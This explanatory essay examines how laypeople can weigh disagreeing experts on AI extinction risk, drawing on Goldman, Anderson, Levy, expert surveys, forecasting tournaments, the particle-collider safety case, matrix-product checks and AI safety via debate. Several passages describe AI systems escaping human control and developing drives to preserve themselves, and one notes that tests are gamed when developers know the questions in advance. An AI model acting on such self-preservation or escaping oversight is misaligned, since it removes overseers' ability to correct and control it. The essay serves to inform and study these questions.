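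The strongest evidence against motivated numeracy comes from *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). It used a large sample chosen at random to represent the American population, and tested five contentious issues where the original study had tested one. People read the tables more accurately when the result agreed with their politics, but more numerate people were more accurate whether or not it did. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* only partly fits these results. More numerate people were less lopsided in how they judged two invented studies, but the data couldn't settle whether numeracy changed how much their existing attitudes influenced them.

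The claim that mathematical skill makes partisans worse at reading evidence now looks poorly supported. Skill with numbers helps people read a table correctly, but they still seem to read it more accurately when they like the result.

Interpreting the tables is very different from judging whether AI is dangerous. The tables contain everything needed for the right answer, whereas most arguments about AI depend on premises that nobody can settle by calculation. The Harvard survey doesn't show whether mathematical knowledge affects this judgement, because its questions were about people's familiarity with the arguments, not their knowledge of mathematics. AI researchers have more mathematical training than almost any other group, yet they disagree widely about the chance of extinction.

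## Choosing between experts who disagree

A commenter on an internet forum, a self-described complete layperson with a strong interest in science, had read a post calling for a shutdown of AI development and didn't know what to make of it. The commenter had noticed that some very smart people in the field seemed to think the risk was basically zero, while others were very worried. The commenter's examples of unworried experts were Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Andrew Ng, who has taught machine learning to a huge online audience.

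Weighing the arguments didn't seem to help, because somebody who knew far more about AI had already heard and rejected whichever argument the commenter found convincing. That argument might well contain a flaw that a layperson would miss. Someone replied that smart people often believe silly things for silly reasons. The commenter answered that a layperson still couldn't tell which of the two beliefs was silly.

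A novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree faces what Goldman calls the novice/2-expert problem. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or doesn't trust them enough to use them in judging the experts. A juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses is in a similar position, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman suggests five comparable checks on experts: how they perform in argument, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified judges think of them, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

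The last check depends on the distinction between esoteric statements, which a novice can't find out the truth of, and exoteric statements, which a novice can. Goldman points out that the same statement can change from one to the other. In 2000, only specialists could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone outdoors there will be able to tell.

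Anyone will eventually be able to check some claims about AI, such as whether a system has passed a particular exam by a particular date, just as anyone can check a predicted eclipse. Many other claims that nobody can check today will remain uncheckable for as long as the answer matters. The claim that AI will cause human extinction could be confirmed only when it was too late to be useful. The claim that AI will never do so is no easier to check, because a year without extinction doesn't rule it out in later years.

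### Performance in argument

A novice usually can't judge an expert's premises or how well they support the conclusion, but Goldman thinks the novice may still learn something from how the experts debate. Suppose one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. The first expert probably knows more about the subject, but the novice still can't tell whether the answers are correct, so the debate is evidence about the expert rather than the claim.

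At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, an audience had to choose between experts who disagreed about whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Support for the motion fell from 67% of the audience before the debate to 64% afterwards. The organisers award victory to the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won with a minority of the vote.

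A novice can learn very little from the vote. A shift of three points is small, and it measures how persuasive the speakers were, which depends on charm and timing as well as knowledge. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. To apply his test, a novice would have to go through a recording, write down each objection and note whether the other side answered it.

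Even this careful version of the test rarely separates the leading figures in AI, because they have heard each other's objections many times. LeCun has compared AI to the jet engine, which engineers made reliable through years of refinement. His opponents answer that engineers could study crashes and try again, whereas nobody could try again after losing control of a superintelligence. LeCun replies that development will be gradual enough to correct mistakes. A novice can see that each side has a reply but can't judge which reply is better. The test works best against people who repeat a claim after hearing a reason to doubt it.

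### Agreement among experts

The size of a group of experts is a reason to side with it only if its members are independent, meaning that one expert's agreement isn't merely a copy of another's opinion. If ten people repeat a rumour that they all heard from the same neighbour, the tenth adds nothing to what the first said. Goldman gives the similar example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes.

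Suppose an expert would warn of a certain danger 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. Her warning is then four times as likely if the danger is real. A novice who initially gave the danger a 50% chance of being real should raise that to 80% after hearing her warning.

Goldman uses a standard rule of probability to work out how much evidence a second expert adds. He divides the chance that the second expert agrees with the first if the danger is real by the chance that they agree if it isn't. He then multiplies the strength of the original evidence by this ratio to get the strength of the combined evidence.

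| Second expert | Agrees if the danger is real | Agrees if it isn't | Combined evidence | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Fully independent | 80% | 20% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Partly independent | 90% | 60% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Agrees 40% of the time regardless | 40% | 40% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The last row shows that a second expert can disagree often and still add no evidence, if his agreement has no connection with whether the danger is real. Three fully independent experts provide stronger evidence (64 to 1) than a hundred people who all copy one equally good expert (4 to 1).

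In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Readers cannot easily tell how many of them formed that opinion independently. Many people who work on AI safety entered the field because they read the same few books and essays. Sceptics also learn from one another, and a doctoral student whose supervisor laughs at talk of extinction may never look into the risk.

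Goldman allows experts to influence each other, as they inevitably do in any real science. An expert who listens to a colleague's reasons, looks for flaws in them, and then agrees provides additional evidence. Somebody who worked on neural networks for decades without much worry and then changed their mind is therefore better evidence than somebody who chose the field because they were already worried. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, both became much more worried around 2023. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher who studied the arguments for years and came to think the danger was small would be better evidence than an engineer who had never read them.

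In *When experts disagree* (2007), the philosopher David Coady says he thinks Goldman dismisses followers too quickly. Coady agrees that it is often a bad idea to side with the larger number of experts, but denies that agreement is always worthless when it isn't independent. He argues that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing.

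A follower's agreement can be evidence even if he hasn't checked the expert's claim, because his choice of whom to follow can be informative. To modify the example, suppose the novice doesn't know whether the first expert is a good one, who is right 80% of the time, or a bad one, who is right half the time. If the two are equally likely, her warning is evidence of only about 1.9 to 1. Then the novice learns that a careful person has compared many experts and decided to believe whatever this one says. If that raises the chance that she is a good expert to 90%, her warning becomes evidence of about 3.3 to 1.

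Goldman's formula can accommodate this. A careful follower is more likely to have chosen an expert who gets things right, so he is more likely to repeat a warning if it is true. But the example shows that a novice needs to know how people came to follow an expert, not just that they follow her.

Coady also finds some truth in Goldman's principle, and uses research on information cascades to show it. A cascade can start when people decide one after another and each can see what the earlier ones chose. If the first two diners on a street pick the same restaurant, the third may sensibly ignore her own slight preference for the one next door, and so may everyone after her. A full restaurant may then reflect the judgement of only two people. Opinions about AI could spread similarly through a research laboratory, whether the first people to speak were alarmed or dismissive.

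### Credentials

Goldman treats degrees and prizes as another form of agreement, since the people who award them have judged that the expert knows the subject. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the same award for related work, so it doesn't help a reader choose between them on AI. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, but that is no reason to think his opinion of AI risk became more accurate.

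It is also unclear what expertise the question requires. Goldman distinguishes between experts in the strong sense, who have many true beliefs about the main questions in a field and can use them to answer new ones, and experts in the weak sense, who know the evidence and what prominent people in the field think of it. Hinton and LeCun are experts in the strong sense on how to train neural networks. There may be experts only in the weak sense on whether future systems will escape human control, and some people with excellent credentials may not be experts on that question in either sense.

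*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some evidence of this. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. He asked how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea behind the power-seeking theorems. Only 21% knew the term at least fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The paper's summary describes the 21% as the share who had heard of the term, which understates how many had.

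People who knew the safety terms better tended to be more worried. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. This may be true, but people who find a subject unconvincing also tend not to learn its vocabulary. Similarly, people who know what a rising sign is are probably more likely to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence that astrology is true.

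The link was also weak in places. Knowing about instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the rest. A novice could use that finding to dismiss the worried experts as easily as they could use the first one to dismiss the sceptics.

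### Interests

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, it makes sense to believe the other. Goldman adds that interests can distort sincere opinions too. He cites a 1999 analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have chosen to fund research on the more promising drugs, but readers still have reason to be more careful with the studies they funded.

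AI companies are harder to assess because some of them both sell the product and warn about it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Such a warning may be especially credible because it could hurt the company's own sales. It may also advertise how powerful the product is and encourage rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Ng has accused large companies of using warnings this way. A company could issue the same warning in either case, so the warning does little to show which interpretation is right.

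When the same company gives an assurance, its interest is easier to identify. A company that says its new model is safe to release will make money if people believe it. That doesn't make the assurance false, but it means the company's word adds little to whatever evidence it publishes.

People who resign in order to speak freely seem more trustworthy. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Giving up money is good evidence that someone is sincere but much weaker evidence that they are right, since people have given up far more for beliefs that turned out to be false. Someone who has resigned over a danger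 also has a reputation that depends on the danger being real.

The sceptics have interests too. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, then left to found a company based on a different approach to AI, so he benefits if investors think today's chatbots are a dead end. Ng invests in AI companies. Goldman's test works when the two sides clearly differ in their interests, but here it is hard to find anyone knowledgeable who has nothing at stake.

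He thinks a bias that affects a whole field is more serious, because novices can hardly detect it. Researchers competing for money may get into the habit of exaggerating how strong their evidence is, especially to outsiders. This could happen in AI safety, where frightening results attract attention and donations, and in mainstream machine learning, where impressive results do.

### Past predictions

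Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Someone who can't repair a car can still see that it runs after one mechanic has worked on it but not after another has. Guessing correctly is unlikely when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor chooses a medicine. People with good records can then vouch for others they have trained or examined.

The most famous people in AI have mixed records. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they do within five years, or possibly ten, but hospitals are still training them. In 2022 LeCun said on a podcast that a system trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering questions about such situations correctly. A non-specialist can check both predictions, but two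 well-known mistakes are a poor sample of these men's predictions, and people tend to remember the mistakes that suit their side.

Forecasting tournaments avoid this by giving everyone the same questions and recording all the answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran one on threats to humanity. The participants included specialists in AI and other fields, as well as superforecasters, who have outstanding records on shorter-term political and economic questions. The median superforecaster put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%.

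By 2025 some of the shorter-term questions had answers. In July 2025 AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. On four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. Both groups had expected much slower progress. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

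On the Olympiad question, the specialists gave the actual result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters somewhat less on AI. But the four benchmark questions aren't independent tests, since someone who expected slow progress in general would do badly on all of them. Across questions on all subjects, the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. It also didn't find that people with more accurate short-term forecasts held systematically different views about extinction.

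Predicting what AI will be able to do is also different from predicting what harm it will cause. Somebody might correctly expect rapid progress but be wrong about whether people can control the results. These records are most useful for judging claims about how soon AI will gain some ability, which are only part of the argument about danger.

A further problem remains even when records are perfect. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists trying to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist keeps tossing the coin and interprets the results with more or less error. They can all see how accurate each other's predictions have been, and each picks the people with the best records as informants. In one version the scientists only note who the best predictors are, while in the other they also adjust their own beliefs towards their informants' beliefs.

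The scientists in the second version ended up less accurate on average, and the community became worse at recognising its real experts. Huang explains that everyone settled too early on the opinions of a small group, some of whom had presumably just been lucky at the start. The model is very simple, and it concerns scientists who rely on each other rather than one outsider who consults them. It still gives a reason to be cautious about forecasters who can see and copy a few admired colleagues, because a good record shared by many people may reflect the judgement of only a few.

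### What the experts disagree about

The forum commenter originally asked why people who know so much about AI disagree, and none of these checks explains that. Someone in the discussion suggested that the arguments are more philosophical than scientific, and that philosophers disagree all the time. Two studies offer more specific explanations.

Field found that his respondents' opinions tended to fall into two groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Academics gave the statement that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI an average rating of 2.93, and safety researchers gave it 1.29, on a scale from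 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The survey included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that Field attended, so their average may not be typical. About 10% of the people contacted responded, and those who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to do so. Despite their differences, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though a person could agree with that and still think the risks are small.

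Field also had each respondent read a warning from a leading researcher, a dramatic account of the near future, or an ordinary news article. None of the texts measurably changed what people believed. This suggests that experts don't disagree simply because one side hasn't heard a particular argument, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed the arguments guests made on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to list each speaker's premises, including unstated ones, and sort them into types. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction to find where the two first diverged.

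| Type of disagreement | Example | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Would good AI systems make failures recoverable? | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Will AI improve gradually? | 25.7% |
| Factual | Have countermeasures always followed breakthroughs? | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | How bad would a given outcome be? | 11.1% |

Most of the remaining disagreements were about definitions. Factual statements made up almost 39% of the premises but only 19% of the disagreements, so the two sides mostly accept the same facts about the present. For example, LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the chance of catastrophe at 99%, agree about the current state of the technology, and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks people will have AI assistants that block hostile systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.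 Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and argues that extinction leaves no second chance.

The guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample of experts. The sorting also relied on language models, although two human coders checked the extracted arguments for thirty speakers. Koçak and colleagues point out that a separate project, in which opposing experts discussed AI risk for months, also found that the experts disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts rather than values.

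If this is right, a non-specialist can ask more precise questions than "who should I believe?" One is whether AI abilities will arrive gradually, and some evidence about that becomes public every year. Another is whether good AI systems would protect people from bad ones, which is harder to know because a test would require systems much more powerful than today's. LeCun's Turing Award may give his opinion some weight on the first question, but it seems much less relevant to the second, which also depends on how people and institutions would behave.

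### When there is no consensus

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher, is more optimistic than Goldman about what laypeople can do. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that citizens don't need to assess complex science themselves if they can reliably tell what trustworthy scientists agree on. She proposes four things to check:

- Expertise: whether the person is trained and active in the field, and whether other specialists use their work.
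- Honesty: whether they have conflicts of interest or have misled people before.
- Responsibility: whether they submit their work to other experts and respond to objections.
- Consensus: whether the great majority of trustworthy experts agree.

To illustrate irresponsibility, she imagines someone who denies evolution, claiming that no fossils show one species changing into another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. The denier just repeats that there are no such fossils. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that the denier hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

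Anderson applies her criteria to the claim that human activity is warming the planet, and concludes that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the internet can easily do the same. For climate science that seems broadly right, since major scientific academies have published their conclusions and surveys of researchers agree with them. Other parts of her checklist are harder to apply, because few people leave school able to recognise fabricated data or judge whether a survey chose its experts fairly. She also acknowledges that American public opinion lagged behind the scientific consensus on warming, so people who can apply the criteria evidently don't always do so.

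AI researchers have no comparable consensus on extinction, as the spread of their estimates shows. The forum commenter contrasted AI with climate science, where most experts had come to agree fairly quickly once the evidence was in. The first three criteria can still exclude some people, such as a company spokesman with no technical background or a commentator who never responds to objections. But Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all do well enough to deserve a hearing, so readers can't use the checklist to choose between them.

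The criteria work better on narrower claims. Experts who disagree about extinction may agree that nobody can yet fully explain why a large neural network gives the answers it does, or that current systems sometimes behave in ways their developers didn't intend. A non-specialist can accept these claims for much the same reasons as the claim about warming. They may be enough to cast doubt on a company's promise that its system will never misbehave, and on anyone's claim to know exactly what a future system will want.

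### Whether the checks require expertise

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that only people who are already experts can use criteria like these well. Scientists have to rely on each other, so when they agree, a novice can't tell healthy reliance from groupthink without knowing how the particular field works. Judging interests also takes expertise, because almost all researchers need funding and want prestige, and the novice has to judge whose incentives distort their work more.

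Experts' track records can also be hard to judge. If a mechanic replaces a car's brake pads and the new ones work, the driver learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the car needed them. During the Covid pandemic, economists and epidemiologists disagreed about whether lockdowns had succeeded, because they disagreed about which benefits and harms to count. Someone who wanted to choose between them by their track records would first have had to decide which ones to count.

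Levy compares the novice to an expert who "trespasses" by making confident judgements in a field other than their own. Philosophers regard such judgements as unreliable even though the trespasser is highly trained in another field. A novice who decides which side has the better track record or the healthier culture is also judging outside their own field, and has less training than the trespasser.

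In his view, people who use the criteria mostly extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities and newspapers will trust the experts they recommend, while someone who trusts a rival set of institutions will check credentials just as carefully and reach the opposite conclusion. In the AI dispute, likewise, a person who trusts the effective altruism movement and a person who trusts the technology industry can both go through Goldman's list and feel that it confirms their view.

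The best reply starts from Levy's concession, in a footnote, that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one. The person choosing can rely on facts both sides accept, without first deciding which institutions to trust. For example, LeCun's supporters and Yampolskiy's both accept that AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, so anyone can use that result to compare forecasts made in 2022.

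Levy replies that if a check were that easy, people would already have used it and settled the dispute. But this applies mainly to old disputes. New evidence about AI appears every few months, and some predictions made last year can only now be checked. Looking only at disputes that have lasted also makes the criteria seem less useful than they are, because it leaves out the disputes they settled, such as whether a particular astronomer can predict eclipses.

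This reply achieves less than Goldman and Anderson hoped. It supports using track records to judge claims about what AI will soon be able to do, and it lets novices rule out people who fail by standards everyone accepts. But the two sides agree on few facts that would settle whether advanced AI will escape control, and on that question Levy's objection seems largely correct. He thinks effort would be better spent making reliable sources easier to recognise, as societies did with trade associations and other safeguards when buyers could no longer know every seller personally.

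### Suspending judgement

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the experts reach a consensus. Scott Alexander gives a different reason for doing so in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was younger, he read books by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his theories, and found them convincing. Then he read the critics and found them so convincing that he felt foolish for believing Velikovsky. Then he read the replies to the critics, which convinced him again, and so on.

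Alexander concluded that if false arguments in a subject sound as good to him as true ones, he can't use how convincing an argument is to judge whether it's true. He decided to stop following such arguments and accept what historians generally believe. He thinks many people are right to disregard an argument even when they can't say what is wrong with it, because a person who acts on every argument they can't refute will eventually act on a disastrous one.

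This is sensible advice about Velikovsky, because almost all historians reject his theories. Experts on AI disagree, so it is unclear what someone who ignores the arguments should believe instead. Many people would assume by default that life will go on much as before. That may be a reasonable starting point, but it is close to LeCun's conclusion, so someone who adopts it has taken a side without noticing.

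Suspending judgement means giving weight to both sides, and there are several ways to do this. Suppose one expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and an equally credible one puts it at 0.1%. The ordinary average is about 5%. The geometric mean, which METR uses for task times, is 1%, because 10% is ten times 1% and 0.1% is a tenth of it. The two results differ by a factor of about five, and neither method is obviously correct.

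Both methods also reward exaggeration. If the more optimistic expert changes her estimate from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the ordinary average hardly moves, but the geometric mean falls from 1% to about 0.03%. If the more worried expert goes from 10% to 90%, the ordinary average rises from 5% to 45%, while the geometric mean rises only to 3%. Someone who averages experts' estimates without asking how they reached them therefore gives the most influence to whoever is willing to name the most extreme number.

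A person can also suspend judgement on one question but not others. The forum commenter might reasonably have no opinion on whether a superintelligence would escape control, and still conclude from the forecasting results that AI abilities have tended to arrive sooner than most experts expected. Waiting for more evidence makes sense for questions about when abilities will arrive, because new results keep coming in. It makes less sense for irreversible decisions, because someone else may make them before the experts agree.

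## Testing a claim without following all of it

A person who can't follow a whole argument can still test parts of it, or test its conclusion another way. The simplest test is to allow for the chance that the argument contains a mistake.

### Allowing for a mistake

Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. They write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", and apply a standard rule of probability:

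P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The first product covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second covers the case where it isn't.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives one in a million. The risk if the argument is sound adds almost nothing, so the reader's estimate should be about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. It would be about the same if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

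An error rate of one in a thousand is not too high a guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on them.

The same formula works for warnings. Suppose a book argues that AI will almost certainly cause human extinction, and extinction is 99% likely if the argument is sound. The argument has four premises, and a reader gives each an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If the argument fails, the reader still gives extinction a 5% chance, because it could happen another way.

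| | Assurance | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound | 1 in a billion | 99% |
| Chance that the argument is sound | 99.9% | 41% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it isn't | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| Overall probability | about 1 in a million | about 44% |

The answer for the assurance depends almost entirely on how likely the outcome is if the argument is wrong, which is usually the hardest number to estimate, while the answer for the warning depends mostly on how likely the argument is to be sound. If the reader gives each premise of the warning only a 50% chance, the overall probability of extinction falls to about 11%, and over two-fifths of that comes from the 5% allowed for other routes to extinction. A weak premise in a warning therefore lowers the estimate but may not make it small.

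Multiplying the probabilities of premises can also mislead, because almost any conclusion looks unlikely once someone splits the argument for it into twenty steps and gives each an 80% chance. A reader should ask whether every step is necessary and whether anyone has counted the same doubt twice.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning wouldn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that no known mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, in answer to a similar objection people sometimes make, that warnings about AI rely on tiny probabilities of enormous harm.

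### A judge and a particle collider

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva. Critics feared that it would produce a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had co-written the main safety analysis spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1). Nobody can be that sure that a long argument contains no mistake.

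The analysis was stronger than you would conclude from this number, because it contained three arguments. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would have produced black holes that lodged in the Earth long ago without destroying it. If they also lost their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a one in ten chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a thousand. However, a single misunderstanding of gravity could undermine more than one of them.

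Ord and colleagues still wanted further work. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept a risk of 1,000 expected deaths, and that one in 10,000 safety arguments as good as this one had a serious flaw. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume it was that low.

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, asked what a judge should do if somebody sued to stop the collider. Always refusing would put scientists beyond the reach of the law, while always agreeing would let anyone stop a project they found too complicated to understand. Weighing costs and benefits didn't help either. At $5 million a life, the lives of everyone then alive were worth $30 quadrillion, and counting future generations raised the figure to several septillion. But American law generally awards nothing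 for death itself, so the loss from an instant end of the world might instead be valued at zero.

Johnson proposed that the judge look for four sources of error that she could understand without knowing physics. The underlying theory might be wrong, or the scientists might have made a slip. Social pressure might have kept them from taking the danger seriously, or they might have a personal interest in the answer.

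She could see, for example, that the reasons for thinking colliders were safe had kept changing. In 1999 the reason was that no accelerator would be powerful enough to make black holes. In 2001 theorists showed that the new collider might be. By 2003 the reason was that the black holes would evaporate, and in 2004 a respected physicist questioned that. The 2008 analysis relied partly on observations of eight white dwarf stars, and for five of them it cited only one paper. A report on an earlier collider had put the risk of destroying the Earth below one in 5,000 and called that a comfortable margin of error. Its authors revised the figure to one in 50,000 after a physicist at Cambridge objected.

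Johnson thought all this looked bad for CERN, but he took no position on whether to stop the collider. He wanted a judge to decide after hearing witnesses and seeing internal documents.

His tests help a judge decide how far to trust a safety argument, but they are little help in estimating how likely a disaster is if the argument fails. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a serious gap in the safety case for the earlier collider, which had been running for five years. After fixing it, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The original limit had been two in a billion, so the flaw in the argument did not mean the danger was greater.

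The tests apply just as strictly to warnings. Theories about how AI might escape control are new and have changed quickly, and many of the people who work on them know one another. *AI 2027* replaced its forecasting model within a year. Anyone who distrusted CERN on these grounds would also have to distrust the people giving these warnings.

### Checking an answer without working it out

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633.

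In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick check of this kind for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation. A matrix is a table of numbers. To get the number in a given row and column of the product, one multiplies each number in that row of the first matrix by the matching number in that column of the second, then adds the results. For two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications.

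Suppose a company provides two matrices, A and B, and says that a third, C, is their product. A checker tosses a coin for each column of C and adds the columns that come up heads into a single column. She then adds the same-numbered columns of B and multiplies A by the result. If C is correct, this always matches the column she got from C. The check needs only about a million multiplications.

Suppose the rows of A are 1, 2 and 3, 4, and the rows of B are 2, 0 and 1, 3. The rows of the correct product are 4, 6 and 10, 12, but the company's answer, C, wrongly has 13 instead of 12. If only the first coin comes up heads, the checker gets 4 and 10 from both calculations and misses the mistake. She also misses it if both coins come up tails, because then there is nothing to add. If only the second coin comes up heads, she catches the mistake, because C gives 6 and 13 while the other calculation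 gives 6 and 12. She also catches it if both come up heads, so she misses the mistake in two of the four cases.

If C contains a wrong number, the coin for its column decides whether that error enters the total for its row. Once the checker has tossed the coins for all the other columns, the errors in that row may cancel out if this last coin shows heads or if it shows tails, but not in both cases. Each check therefore misses a wrong answer with a probability of at most 1/2, and the chance that twenty checks all miss it is less than one in a million.

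A patient person could do this without being able to prove that it works. But the company must not know the coin tosses in advance, or it could choose a wrong answer that would pass. Safety tests have the same weakness when a developer knows the questions beforehand. The check also shows only that the multiplication is right, not that A and B contain the right numbers. Nobody has a comparable check for whether an AI system will harm people.

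### What a computer-checked proof settles

Mathematicians can now write a proof in a formal language and have a program check that every step follows from earlier steps or from stated assumptions. Fatigue and the author's reputation don't affect the check. Such a check would help the mathematician who wondered whether he could cite a theorem with a 1,728-page proof. If a program has checked a proof, a non-specialist has little reason to worry about gaps in it, apart from a small chance that the program is faulty.

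The program can't check whether the theorem means what people think it means, or whether its bridge premise is true. A developer with a computer-checked proof that its AI system never sends out customers' data would still have to show that staff had set the permissions correctly.

The formal statement of a theorem is often short even when its proof is very long. A non-specialist can therefore ask an independent expert to translate the statement, usually a page or so, into plain English and say what it leaves out. This is much less work for the expert than checking the proof.

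### Letting two sides argue

Most safety claims have no quick check and no formal proof. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested that a person might still judge an AI system's answer if an equally capable system tried to refute it. The two systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

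One of their examples concerns prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Suppose Alice misstates how many primes there are below a million. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. If her answers add up to her total, at least one must be false, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half he chose, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. The judge has only had to add Alice's answers and test one number instead of a million.

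Irving and colleagues also proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only limited calculation could settle some problems far too long for her to solve alone. They offered the proof as an analogy, since real debaters aren't perfect and real judges make mistakes.

In an early test, published in 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about a story that the judges hadn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. But the debaters could quote the story, and the judges could trust that the quotations were real. Debaters making predictions about AI have no such text to quote. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate wasn't significantly better than asking a weak AI judge the question directly.

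Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their five human experiments had 507 participants and covered ten scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate between two copies of a strong AI system raised the judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. When one system argued for a single answer and the judge could question it, accuracy did not really change (51% before, 49% after). Combining several judges' weighted votes raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

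These gains are real but modest, since guessing would be right half the time. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 51% to 58%, could easily be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar advantage for debate over a single adviser when people, including those with strong opinions, judged claims about Covid-19.

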